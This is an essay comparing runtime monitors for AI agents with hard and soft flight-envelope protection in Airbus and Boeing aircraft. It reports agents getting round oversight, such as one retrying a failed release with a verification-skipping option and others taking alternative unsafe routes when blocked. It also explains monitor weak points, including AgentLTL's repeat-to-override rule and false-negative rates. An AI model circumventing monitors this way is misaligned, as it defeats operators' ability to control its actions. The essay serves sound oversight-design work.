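# Hard overrides and graded intervention in the automated oversight of AI agents

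## Monitors for AI agents and the comparison with aircraft

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or making payments. A monitor is an automated system that checks those actions before they run and can intervene. It can stop an action with a hard override, or veto, which the agent cannot reverse. It can instead use a graded intervention, which becomes stronger as the risk increases, such as a warning, a smaller version of the action, a delay or a request for confirmation.

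Aircraft designers have argued over much the same choice between hard overrides and graded intervention since the 1980s, when computers began to relay airline pilots' inputs to the control surfaces. Airbus built limits that the pilot cannot exceed, and Boeing later built limits that resist the pilot but can be overridden. Aviation has decades of accident reports, flight tests and regulation to draw on, while monitors for AI agents have been in use for only a few years. The aviation record is therefore useful, though only part of it applies to AI agents.

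### From proposal to execution

A tool call is a single action that an agent asks its software to carry out. It consists of the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance "delete" and the location of a folder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of such actions. The language model only writes text, so the folder isn't deleted until another program reads the call and runs it. The monitor acts after the model writes the call and before the program runs it.

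*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The monitor intercepts a proposed tool call t, suspends it, and uses a function Δ to predict the resulting state s′ = Δ(s, t), where s is the current state of the system. A policy then classifies s′ as Allow or Block. On Allow, the tool runs and s′ becomes the actual state. On Block, the monitor discards the prediction, the system stays as it was, and the agent receives feedback it can use to try something else.

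All of this assumes that the monitor can block the agent's actions. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes software that holds an operation until monitors reach a verdict from software that only observes events and cannot block them after the fact. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent never holds the credentials for a consequential action and a separate connector needs a current permission to use them. Without something of this kind, a monitor on the agent's file tool cannot stop the agent from acting through a second, unmonitored command line.

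Suppose an operator, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who answers for the result, tells an agent to free some disk space and goes to lunch. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one called "renders_old" that nobody has opened for a year, and proposes to delete it. The monitor could:

- allow the call;
- warn the agent that the folder has no backup, and leave it free to go ahead;
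- reduce the action, by moving the folder to the recycle bin;
- hold the call and ask the operator;
- refuse.

Only the refusal is a hard override, and it is hard only for the agent if the operator can lift it. One monitor can also combine hard and soft responses. *RATION* (2026) blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule and asks the agent to reconsider a call that crosses a softer threshold.

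Real agents have made this kind of mistake. PiunikaWeb (2025) relayed a user's report that Google's Antigravity coding agent had wiped the D: drive while clearing a project's cache, because it ran the command on the root of the drive. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison posted an explanation by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux of a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files (Willison, 2026). According to Sottiaux, the model would try to redefine the home folder as a temporary directory and then delete the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can touch) and no automatic review. That pattern is consistent with the case for monitors, but it doesn't show how many of the deletions a monitor would have stopped.

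### Why people hand approval to monitors

The obvious way to check an agent is to have a person do it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems, four plugins and five academic designs that pause the agent so that a human can decide. Some of them ask before every action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally came close to that. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command.

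People stop reading these prompts. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. But in the same data, users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when the question seems worth their attention. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, so for many users the realistic alternative to an automated monitor is no checks at all.

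Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated monitor blocked 937 (89%). The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that the monitor had allowed. By subtraction, 110 got past both. As the testers tired, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

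These are a vendor's figures for its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so a developer guarding a real project would probably catch more than 13.6%. That rate would have to be more than six times higher to match the monitor. Still, the monitor misses one planted command in nine, so it does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

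### The flight envelope

The flight envelope is the range of speed, angle, load and bank within which an aircraft can fly safely. Airbus explains that outside it, the pilot may lose control or the structure may be damaged. In older aircraft, the controls resist the pilot and warnings sound, but nothing prevents a stall. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* makes this point about mechanical systems generally. In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's inputs into electrical signals for the control surfaces, so a designer can build the limits into the computers.

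Airbus holds that the computers should not let the pilot exceed the limits while its systems are working normally. In an emergency, the pilot can then pull the stick fully back and repeatedly get the most that the computers allow, without stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

Boeing holds that protection should deter the pilot from crossing a limit but not prevent the pilot from doing so, as its engineer Gregg Bartley explained in *Boeing B-777* (2001). The controls grow heavier near the limit, but a pilot who thinks it necessary can overcome the resistance with more force, for example to avoid a mountain.

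In the terms of *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the Air Line Pilots Association, Airbus's boundary is a hard limit and Boeing's is a soft one. Regulators have accepted both. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes in its *Special Conditions* (2023) for the Airbus A321neo XLR that pilots can override the limits in some designs and not in others. SKYbrary's *SE040* reproduces a safety recommendation that new aircraft have protections "using hard or soft limits". For years there was no common standard to meet, and the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) describes manufacturers diverging, each with its own custom conditions.

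Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents are down 89% in the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. But newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, and the figure does not separate hard limits from soft ones. Builders of AI monitors also have no official verdict to follow on which kind of limit is better.

### Two parties in the cockpit, three around an agent

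A conflict over control in an aircraft involves the pilot and the flight envelope protection, while one in an agent system involves the agent, the monitor and the human operator. In both cases, whoever writes the limits also influences the outcome.

| Role | Aircraft | Agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Issues the commands | Pilot | Agent |
| Limits the commands | Flight control computers | Monitor |
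| Answers for the result | Pilot | Operator |
| Writes the limits beforehand | Manufacturer, under a regulator | Monitor's vendor, or the operator's engineers |

The table lists the pilot in two jobs, which an agent system divides between a machine and a person. The lessons from aircraft that apply depend on whether one treats the machine or the person as the pilot.

If the agent is compared to the pilot, the lessons that carry over concern behaviour at the limit. A pilot needs to know roughly where the limit lies, notice when the computer has changed a command, and return to normal flight afterwards. An agent needs the equivalent abilities to do useful work under a monitor. The pilot's claim to an override does not carry over. Rogers bases it partly on the US rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. No such rule covers an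 agent, which is not liable for a lost folder, and people install the monitor because they doubt the agent's judgement.

Rogers's second argument, that designers can never predict every contingency, does apply to AI agents. A rule against deleting any folder above a certain size will eventually block a deletion that the operator badly wants. Somebody has to be able to lift the limit, and with an agent the natural candidate is the operator.

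If the operator is treated as the pilot, the debate about who has the authority to override, how quickly, and on what information becomes relevant. The weak point of this comparison is that the operator is often elsewhere. A pilot has both hands near the controls, feels the force build and can see the hillside, while an operator returning after time away sees a line of text and two buttons. Boeing's soft limit works because crossing it takes deliberate effort. An approval prompt that people accept 97% of the time, with one keystroke, resembles a soft limit but takes almost no effort to cross.

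Some systems inform the agent before the operator. When Claude Code blocks an action, it first gives the agent a reason. The human hears of it if the agent asks for approval, or after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* also puts the rules under an engineer's control rather than the agent's. The engineer owns the file that lists the possible actions and records which of them are reversible.

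### Where an agent differs from an aircraft

An airliner cannot stop in the air, so its protections must leave it flying. An agent's work can usually wait, so a refusal or a question to the operator is much less disruptive for an agent than for a pilot. But a pause in the middle of a database change may leave the data half converted, and an agent running overnight may have nobody to ask. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, for example, repeated blocks end the process.

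A flight computer can grant part of what the pilot asks for, such as a gentler bank or a slower climb, because a control stick moves through a continuous range. A delete command either runs or does not, and a monitor can reduce an agent's action only where someone has supplied a smaller action to replace it, such as moving the file to the recycle bin. Graded intervention is easier for sequences of tool calls than for single calls. *RATION* keeps running totals across tool calls, and a limit on the number of files deleted in an hour can be raised or lowered by degrees, unlike a limit on one deletion.

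Agents may also adapt to the limit, as pilots may. In its conditions for the A350, the FAA (2014) observed that pilots accustomed to load limiting may feel freer to pull the stick all the way because they know the system will protect the structure. But unlike a pilot who is prevented from banking more steeply, an agent often has several other ways to reach the same end. Among the incidents behind the monitor's design, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists one in which an agent's software release failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skips verification.

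The survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of agents that carry out transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication. If the result holds up, the share of unsafe actions a monitor blocks is a poor indicator of whether agents complete their tasks safely and correctly.

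Safety has no physical boundary for an agent, and this is the hardest difference to engineer away. A wing stalls above a critical angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Test pilots can find that angle, and a sensor can measure how close the aircraft is to it. No sensor can measure whether a folder is safe to delete, because that depends on what the operator meant by "free some space", whether a backup exists, and who else uses the files. Some limits are easy to define, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted folders, but many are not, and writing them down precisely is error-prone. On one benchmark in the same survey, language models that translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language got the meaning right only 25% to 34% of the time.

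Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls (false positives) in a test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own staff. In a small sample of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the monitor let through 17%, or about nine (false negatives). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the dangerous act, such as a deletion, but had misjudged whether the user had consented to it, which is a question a flight computer never has to settle.

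### Four tests

A monitor's accuracy matters, but aircraft automation has long been judged on other qualities too. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA report, lists predictability, subordination to the human, comprehensibility and error tolerance among the attributes automation should have. Four similar tests suit both aircraft and AI agents.

A limit is predictable if the party under it can tell in advance what it will do. The FAA expects an aircraft's response to a control input to be predictable to the pilot. A monitor is unpredictable if it lets the agent delete "renders_old" one day and refuses to let it delete "renders_older" the next for no apparent reason, even if both decisions were defensible.

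The criterion for operator authority is whether the person responsible for the result can get a justified action through. In the FAA's version, protections must not unduly limit manoeuvring or interfere with manoeuvres required in an emergency.

Mode confusion is a mismatch between what the automation is doing and what the person or agent working with it believes it is doing. Billings cites the crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore as a case where the automation worked as designed, but in a mode incompatible with safe flight. The same mismatch can occur when an agent tries to delete a folder and the monitor moves it to the recycle bin without telling the agent. The agent then records a successful deletion, although no disk space has been freed.

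Recovery is the return to safe and useful work after an intervention. The FAA requires that protections not hinder recovery once an aircraft has strayed outside its boundaries. If a monitor stops an AI agent from deleting the largest folder on a full disk, the agent still has the task of freeing up space. It may delete unneeded temporary files or report back and wait, but it may also try to delete the next-largest folder.

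## How hard and soft limits work in fly-by-wire aircraft

In an older aircraft, pulling back on the control column moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's input goes first to a computer, which turns it into movement of the control surfaces according to a rule called a control law. Airbus and Boeing both build their limits into these laws.

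### The Airbus law, from cruise to the stall limit

In normal flight, an Airbus pilot commands a load factor by moving the sidestick forward or back. Load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 g in level flight, and at 2 g the passengers feel twice as heavy. According to Airbus' *Flight Crew Training Manual* (2007) for the A330 and A340, a steady stick input commands a constant load factor. When the pilot lets go, the aircraft keeps its flight path, even if its speed changes.

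The computer does not track load factor alone. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, describe the blend that it uses, which engineers write as C* and pronounce "C-star":

C* = Δn + (V/g) × q

Here Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is the rate at which the nose rises or falls, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and V is a crossover speed of about 240 knots, at which the two terms count equally. Airbus varies the weight on q with airspeed. The computer compares C* with the value the pilot has commanded with the stick and moves the elevator until the two agree. The horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevator, then moves slowly to take over the load. The pilot therefore does not have to trim, or adjust the controls until they need no steady push or pull.

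The trouble comes when the aircraft slows down. A slower wing needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift, so a law that holds the flight path will keep raising the nose, and eventually the wing would stall. Past a threshold angle, which Airbus calls alpha prot, the law therefore switches, and the stick commands angle of attack instead of load factor. With the stick centred, the aircraft holds alpha prot. With the stick fully back, it holds alpha max, which is generally below the angle at which the wing produces the most lift. In between, the angle rises in proportion to the stick:

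angle = alpha prot + d × (alpha max − alpha prot)

where d runs from 0 (centred) to 1 (fully back). If alpha prot were 12° and alpha max 15°, a stick halfway back would command 13.5°. No position of the stick commands 16°, and that is all "hard limit" means here. To get the ordinary law back, the pilot pushes the stick slightly forward.

Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, lists limits on angle of attack, load factor, pitch attitude, bank and speed in the A330's normal law. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and piloted simulator evaluation of adaptive safe flight envelope protection algorithm*, give the values that Airbus uses:

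- load factor between +2.5 g and −1 g in a clean configuration, with flaps, slats and landing gear retracted;
- pitch attitude between 30° nose up and 15° nose down;
- bank up to 67°.

Some of these limits tighten as the aircraft prepares to land. *A320 Protections* (AF330, 2015), a forum post quoting the manual of the smaller A320, gives a load factor range of 0 to +2 g when the aircraft is not in the clean configuration, and a nose-up limit that falls by 5° at low speed.

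The bank and load limits restrict level turns to about the same bank angle. A level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ, which at 67° is about 2.6 g, slightly more than the load limit allows. A pilot therefore could not hold a steeper level turn even if the bank limit permitted it.

The values are also fixed. Lombaerts and colleagues point out that they don't account for damage or icing, although ice on the wings lowers the angle at which the aircraft stalls. In its conditions for the A321neo XLR, the FAA requires the manufacturer to verify that the protection handles the lower stall angle in icing.

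### The Boeing 777 law

The 777 starts from the same C* and adds a term for speed:

C*U = C* − K × (airspeed − reference speed)

The pilot sets the reference speed with switches on the control wheel. With the column at rest, the law holds C*U at zero. If the aircraft is too fast, C* has to be positive to keep the sum at zero, so the nose rises and the aircraft slows. If it is too slow, the nose drops and it speeds up. The constant K has to be small, because a strong speed correction would quickly undo the pilot's changes to the flight path.

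An aircraft that returns to its trimmed speed in this way has speed stability, and the 777's stall protection builds on it. The pilot cannot set a reference speed below a certain minimum. To fly slower than that, the pilot has to keep pulling and cannot trim the force away. Closer to the stall, the force rises more steeply as the column moves back, and the automatic stabiliser trim stops working. A Boeing chart in the FAA's *Low Airspeed Alerting Task* (2022) shows the column force increasing in two stages, rapidly in the second. But the computer never sets a point beyond which the column has no effect.

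Overspeed protection works the same way in the other direction. The pilot cannot trim the aircraft to fly faster than its maximum operating speed and must keep pushing to exceed it. In a steep bank, as Bartley describes, an actuator turns the control wheel back against the pilot's hands, with a force the pilot can overcome.

Boeing 777 pilots can also bypass these protections without physical force. A switch on the overhead panel disconnects the primary flight computers, and simpler electronics then send the pilot's inputs straight to the actuators. People disagree about whether Airbus pilots should have a comparable button.

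### Why Airbus had to protect the edges

One reason for the difference is a certification rule. US standards require the pilot to pull to fly slower than the trimmed speed and push to fly faster, and the speed must return to the trimmed value when the pilot lets go. An aircraft that uses C* alone fails this requirement because it has no trimmed speed in the usual sense. If the pilot raises the nose and leaves the thrust alone, the speed keeps falling. The 777 meets the standard because of the extra term in its control law.

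Airbus had to show by other means that its aircraft were equally safe, and it did so by restoring speed stability at the edges of the flight envelope. Past alpha prot, the angle of attack at which protection begins, the pilot again has to pull back on the stick to fly slower. At the high-speed end, the computer commands the nose up and overrides the pilot's forward stick. According to the FAA's proposed rule for the A350, with the stick fully forward, the speed settles at a ceiling 10 knots below the design dive speed (or the equivalent Mach number), and when the pilot releases the stick, it falls back below the normal maximum operating speed.

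Between normal approach speeds and alpha prot, the stick gives the pilot no sign that the aircraft is slowing down. Airbus's account, reproduced in the FAA document, mentions this lack of feedback as a possible factor in the crash of an A320 at Bangalore. Airbus afterwards added an alert that repeats the word "speed" when the aircraft is low and losing energy. Regulators later required manufacturers to provide either a stick force of at least one pound for every six knots or a distinctive warning that the pilot can stop only by regaining energy.

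Airbus needed strong protection near the stall to meet the certification rule, but a heavier stick that the pilot could still pull through might also have restored speed stability. The pilot cannot override the protection partly because Airbus sidesticks are passive. The computer cannot push back through them as it does through the 777's column and wheel, so a soft limit that works by force would have needed a different stick.

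The FAA accepts a hard limit on angle of attack in place of a stall warning in normal operation, but the manufacturer must prove that the limit works. Test pilots must pull the stick fully back in straight flight and in 30° banked turns, with the engines idling and with power on, and hold it there until the aircraft is steady. In ice-free conditions, they must also do this while the aircraft slows as fast as it can. The aircraft must not stall in any of these tests.

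Boeing made its choice because it wanted pilots to be able to move to the 777 from its older jets without specialised training, and those jets had speed stability and controls that grew heavier near a limit. Niedermeier and Lambregts add that manufacturers tend to keep whatever they chose for their first fly-by-wire model, so that pilots can move between types. The difference between the two companies today therefore comes partly from what each had to certify, and on what hardware, in the 1980s and 1990s, and not purely from a disagreement about how far to trust pilots.

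Research has not settled which control law is better to fly. Among the studies that Niedermeier and Lambregts review, one by Mooij found a small advantage for a law without speed stability. Field's simulator study found no clear preference among pilots. It also found that such a law may have reduced the work of controlling the flight path but led to poorer control of speed. The pilots in Gautrey's simulator study mostly liked not having to trim, but they expected pilots used to this to have more difficulty after a fault, because they would have to relearn trimming just as the aircraft began to behave differently.

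### What happens after a fault

All of these limits depend on sensors and computers. When enough of them fail, the system changes to a simpler control law with fewer protections, which is called reversion. Airbus states that normal law survives any single system failure but that certain multiple failures can remove some or all of the protections. Both manufacturers have two levels below normal:

| Aircraft | Law or mode | What fore-and-aft input does | Protection |
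|---|---|---|---|
| A330 | Normal | Commands load factor, then angle of attack near the stall | All hard limits |
| A330 | Alternate | Usually still commands load factor | Load factor limit stays; angle-of-attack and bank limits go |
| A330 | Direct | Moves the elevator in proportion to the stick | None |
| 777 | Normal | Commands load factor, with a return to the reference speed | Soft limits |
| 777 | Secondary | Works through the flight computers, with fewer functions | None |
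| 777 | Direct | Bypasses the flight computers | None |

Fly-by-wire systems turn off protections that they can no longer provide reliably. The ATSB reports that normal law on the A330 ends if the angle of attack the computer is using is outside the range −10° to +30°. On the 777, losing all air data triggers secondary mode.

Losing a hard limit changes the pilot's situation more than losing a soft one does. A 777 pilot could always stall the aircraft, and after reversion the column gives less warning of a stall. On an A330, the full pull that is safe in normal law can cause a stall in alternate law, so the stall warning becomes more important. In normal law Airbus sets it at an angle of attack of 23°, high enough to avoid unwarranted alarms, but after a reversion it sounds at a threshold that suits the flight conditions. The pilot still has to notice the reversion for these warnings to help,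 and some crews have crashed after reversions whose consequences they did not grasp.

The accident record shows that envelope protection is useful but depends heavily on its sensors. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people and involved no fly-by-wire aircraft. Two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled and crashed soon after the count appeared, and in both cases sensor faults had stopped the protection from working properly. Like Airbus's 89% figure, the count does not separate hard limits from soft ones.

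### Devices between hard and soft

Stall protection predates fly-by-wire. One older device, the stick pusher, forces the control column forward when the angle of attack gets too high. On the Gulfstream G450, a motor first shakes the column to warn the pilot. If the aircraft keeps slowing, the pusher pitches the nose down before the wing stalls.

Some pushers act later. The one on the Bombardier CRJ-200 always fires before the stall, but the one on the larger CRJ-900 fires after the stall whenever the slats (panels on the front of the wing) are out, so in that case it helps end a stall rather than prevent one. A pusher is more forceful than the 777's column because it moves the controls itself instead of just making them heavier. It is still a soft limit, because a pilot who pulls hard enough can hold the column back against it, and can usually switch it off if it fires by mistake.

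A soft limit can also feel hard, and a pilot who doesn't know how to override it could easily mistake it for a hard limit. When the Fokker 100 gets too slow, its automatic throttle adds thrust. According to the manual, if the pilot tries to help by pushing the thrust levers forward, the levers may resist so heavily that they seem blocked. The pilot can overcome the resistance by holding down the disconnect buttons while pushing, although the manual does not recommend this.

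Airbus's hard limit on angle of attack comes at the end of a series of graded responses. As the aircraft slows, the automatic thrust, if it is controlling speed, first keeps the speed from falling below a set minimum. Near the ground, a voice alert then sounds. If the angle of attack keeps rising, a function called alpha floor applies full thrust. The pilot can override every stage except the last, the cap at alpha max. The bank limit has a graded zone too. Up to 33°, the stick commands a rate of roll, and the aircraft holds its bank when the pilot lets go. Beyond 33°, the position of the stick sets the bank angle, so the pilot has to hold the stick over to maintain the bank.

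Dassault's Falcon 7X business jet has both soft and hard limits. As its speed drops into an amber band on the display, the flight computer progressively restores speed stability, so the pilot feels the aircraft resist slowing further. A hard limit on angle of attack applies at the bottom of the range.

An aircraft can briefly exceed a hard limit. France's air accident investigator, the BEA (2021), examined a go-around in which an Airbus pitched up to 30°. It found that the angle of attack reached 16° and stayed above the 15° maximum for one second, until the protection and the pilot's forward stick input reduced it. The speed fell to 96 knots, two knots above the stall speed in level flight. The FAA accepts that gusts, rapid manoeuvres and equipment tolerances can carry an aircraft briefly past a limit, but requires that the aircraft remain safe when they do. A hard limit is therefore best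 understood as a limit on what the pilot can command, with enough margin beyond it to absorb a small overshoot.

### The same pull-up in both aircraft

Suppose an A330 and a 777 are flying slowly towards high ground, with flaps retracted and all systems working. Stall speed is the lowest speed at which the wings can support the aircraft's weight, and each aircraft is flying at 1.3 times that speed. The terrain warning sounds in both aircraft, and each pilot pulls back on the controls.

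At a given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of speed. At 1.3 times stall speed, the wing can therefore produce at most 1.3² = 1.69 times the aircraft's weight, or about 1.7 g. This is below the Airbus load limit of 2.5 g, which an aircraft can reach only at nearly 1.6 times its stall speed. In a faster pull-up, the load limit would act first. A33Zab, in *AF 447 Thread No. 5*, posted a passage on this case in which pilots are told to pull the stick fully back and hold it there. The load limit then protects the structure, and if the danger persists and the aircraft slows, the angle-of-attack limit takes over.

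When an A330 pilot pulls the stick back to its stop at low speed, it feels much as it would at any other time, because the computer cannot push back through it. The nose rises, the control law switches to controlling angle of attack, and the aircraft settles at alpha max, the highest angle the law allows, with slightly less than 1.7 g at first. The alpha floor function adds full thrust if the pilot hasn't already. The pilot then only has to keep the stick back while the computer adjusts the elevator to hold the angle as the speed changes.

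As the 777 slows, its control column grows heavier, at first gradually and then sharply, and near the stall the column starts to shake. The pilot has to decide how hard to pull. Because the A330's alpha max is below the angle of greatest lift, a 777 pilot with a very good touch could get slightly closer to the wing's maximum lift than the A330's computer allows. But a pilot who stops pulling when the column gets heavy leaves some lift unused, and one who pulls too far stalls close to the ground. The pilots' union has flown escape manoeuvres in both types to see how much this matters in practice.

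Once they are clear of the high ground, both pilots release the controls. The 777 lowers its nose and accelerates towards its reference speed. The A330 reduces its angle of attack only to alpha prot, the angle at which its stall protection begins, and stays there, still slow, until its pilot pushes the stick forward.

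## How monitors intervene in an AI agent's actions

When a pilot pulls too hard, a flight computer responds with a movement of the elevator and, on the 777, a heavier column. A monitor's response to an AI agent has three parts: the action that actually runs, the text that the agent gets back, and whatever the operator hears about it. As a function:

intervention(a, c) = (a′, message to the agent, message to the operator)

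The monitor takes a proposed tool call a and its context c, and returns a′, the call that will run. The context includes the agent's earlier calls, the state of the files and the operator's rules. The call runs unchanged if a′ equals a, and nothing runs if a′ is empty.

Control engineers have long worked with the first of these outputs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer between a controller and the machine it steers. The layer takes the machine's state and the controller's desired input and produces the actual input, which must be as close to the desired input as safety allows. The controller may be a pilot or a neural network, and the layer needs no information about how it works.

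The message a monitor returns is also likely to affect what the agent does next. If a monitor stops the deletion of "renders_old", a′ is empty whatever the message says. But if the monitor returns only an error code, the agent may treat the delete tool as broken and look for another. If the message explains that the folder has no backup, the agent can make one and try again.

### Eight responses, from logging to ending the run

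The table applies each response to the agent that wants to delete "renders_old".

| Response | What happens to the folder | Who hears what |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The deletion runs | The operator can read a record later |
| Warn | The deletion runs unless the agent drops it | The agent reads that the folder has no backup |
| Return feedback | Nothing yet; the agent can revise its call | The agent reads what is wrong and what would be acceptable |
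| Shrink | It moves to the recycle bin | The agent should hear of the change |
| Delay | The deletion runs in an hour unless someone cancels it | Agent and operator can both hear of the wait |
| Ask a human | The deletion runs if the operator agrees | The operator gets a question |
| Block | It stays | The agent gets a refusal, usually with a reason |
| End the run | It stays, and the agent stops work | The operator finds an unfinished task |

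*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a monitor that warns the agent by adding a few sentences to its context, for instance after 14 exploratory operations in a row without progress. The warning takes up only 50 to 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the agent can ignore it.

Warnings also lose their effect as a run goes on. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents written guidance before they retried customer-service tasks they had failed. Immediately afterwards, agents followed the guidance in 99% of the 173 reruns. That share was 71% by the fifth tool call and fell below half at the thirteenth. AgentTether can therefore repeat a correction during the run by attaching it to the result of a tool call. A safety warning might last longer than this guidance, which was about completing a task, but it still seems wise to give the warning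 close to the risky action.

Feedback is more useful when it points to an acceptable alternative. The system in *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tracks how data moves between an agent's tool calls. When a call breaks a rule, it returns a message specific to that rule and situation. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded against the agent, and it completed more tasks than it did with no defence.

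A monitor that asks a human for a decision has to ask a useful question. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a monitor that decides whether to execute an action, ask a human or refuse, and gives a reason for its decision. When it asks, it includes a clarifying question. The monitor adds 1.57 seconds to the 3.75 seconds the agent takes per step. A simpler classifier took 0.15 seconds but returned only "safe" or "unsafe", so the operator would have to read the whole record to find out what was wrong.

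Ending the run is the strongest response, but it can come too late to prevent the action that prompted it. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of a failing run. Its candidate rules include stopping after three failed tool calls in a row, or after at least 120 calls with more than 20,000 tokens of output. The monitor stops the agent before the next call to the language model, by which time the tool calls that triggered it have finished. Such a rule can also be wrong. *Your Agent Has a Genome* describes a monitor whose developers switched off a rule that ended long sequences after they found that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time.

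### AgentLTL: an override by repetition

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a language for rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. Before each call runs, the monitor adds it to the record of earlier calls and checks whether it would break any rule in a way that no later call could fix. The monitor can therefore detect a violation of "Back up a folder before deleting it" before the deletion runs. It can check "Cite every search eventually" only when the run is over, because the agent may still add the citation until then. A monitor that acts before each call is thus better at preventing forbidden actions than at catching omissions.

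Each rule has one of four severity levels:

- **Tolerate** logs a warning, and the call runs.
- **Block-and-warn** stops the call and warns the agent, but if the agent's very next call is identical, it runs.
- **Soft-block** stops the call every time and, after repeated violations, ends the run.
- **Hard stop** ends the run at the first violation.

Under block-and-warn, when an agent proposes to delete the folder "renders_old" without a backup, the monitor blocks the call and warns the agent. If the agent immediately repeats the call exactly, the monitor treats the repeat as a deliberate override and lets the deletion run. If the agent adds a slash to the folder's name, the monitor blocks the call again, and the agent would have to repeat the new version to override the block.

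Block-and-warn is therefore a soft limit on the agent, as the 777's heavy column is on the pilot. But a pilot has to pull harder and harder, while an agent only has to repeat its call, which is weak evidence of a considered decision. *Learn then Bet* lists repeated calls with the same tool and input among the possible signs of a failing run, and Zhao and colleagues also saw agents go back to repeating unproductive calls. An agent stuck in a loop could override the limit by accident. Elkoussy and Perez report that agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, but their benchmark used arithmetic tools, which can't delete anything.

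Soft-block is the stricter setting, despite its name. The agent receives an error and can correct itself, but repeating the blocked call never succeeds. In the experiments, the third violation of the same rule ended the run. Elkoussy and Perez defined the hard stop for completeness but did not test it.

They also warn that stopping an agent can do harm. If a monitor ends a run halfway through a transaction, such as a transfer that has debited one account but not yet credited the other, it may leave the system inconsistent. Undoing the completed steps might be better, but none of the four levels can do that. The scale of responses therefore measures how much control the agent loses, and a stronger response isn't always safer.

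### MAS-Guard: the strictest verdict wins

A system often needs several monitors, and they may disagree. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) runs checks in parallel on each event, such as a tool call, a tool's result or a message between agents. Some checks are ordinary code, while others use a language model to look for malicious instructions hidden in a web page or database, or to judge whether the user's request supports a sensitive action.

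The system's owner decides in advance which response each violation gets. There are four:

- **Allow** lets the event through.
- **Reflection** lets it through and gives the agent feedback.
- **Confirmation** pauses it until the user approves.
- **Block** stops it.

When the checks produce different verdicts, the strictest verdict applies. In one of the paper's examples, one agent queries a database and another sends emails. If the owner has forbidden the database agent to contact the email service directly, a few lines of code can reject a message from one to the other, even if the language model classifies its content as harmless.

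When checks disagree, applying the strictest verdict gives predictable results and needs no further model to settle the disagreement. However, each extra check can make the system stricter but never more lenient. If five independent checks each stopped 1% of harmless actions, together they would stop about 4.9%, since 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049. Reflection, which gives the agent feedback on its actions, also suits only behaviour that the agent can correct afterwards. It can't restore a folder that has already been deleted, for example.

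Across six benchmarks and three agent models, MAS-Guard cut the rate of successful attacks by 71.5–86.3% and met Kachuee and colleagues' target for success on harmless tasks. These figures measure the effect of the whole framework, not the separate contribution of the two middle responses.

### Claude Code's auto mode: only the user's words soften a block

In auto mode, Claude Code lets a blocked agent try another approach, but returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that keeps attempting the same forbidden action soon reaches the first limit. The session limit eventually catches an agent that mixes blocked calls with harmless ones, which may never be blocked three times in a row.

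Anthropic's configuration guide sets out the order of the checks. Written rules that forbid a command or require a prompt come first, and the classifier (the language model that judges the remaining calls) comes after them. The classifier then applies four tiers of rules:

1. Hard denials block the action whatever the user has asked for.
2. Soft denials block it unless something in the next two tiers lifts them.
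3. Exceptions in the settings lift matching soft denials.
4. An explicit request from the user lifts the remaining soft denials.

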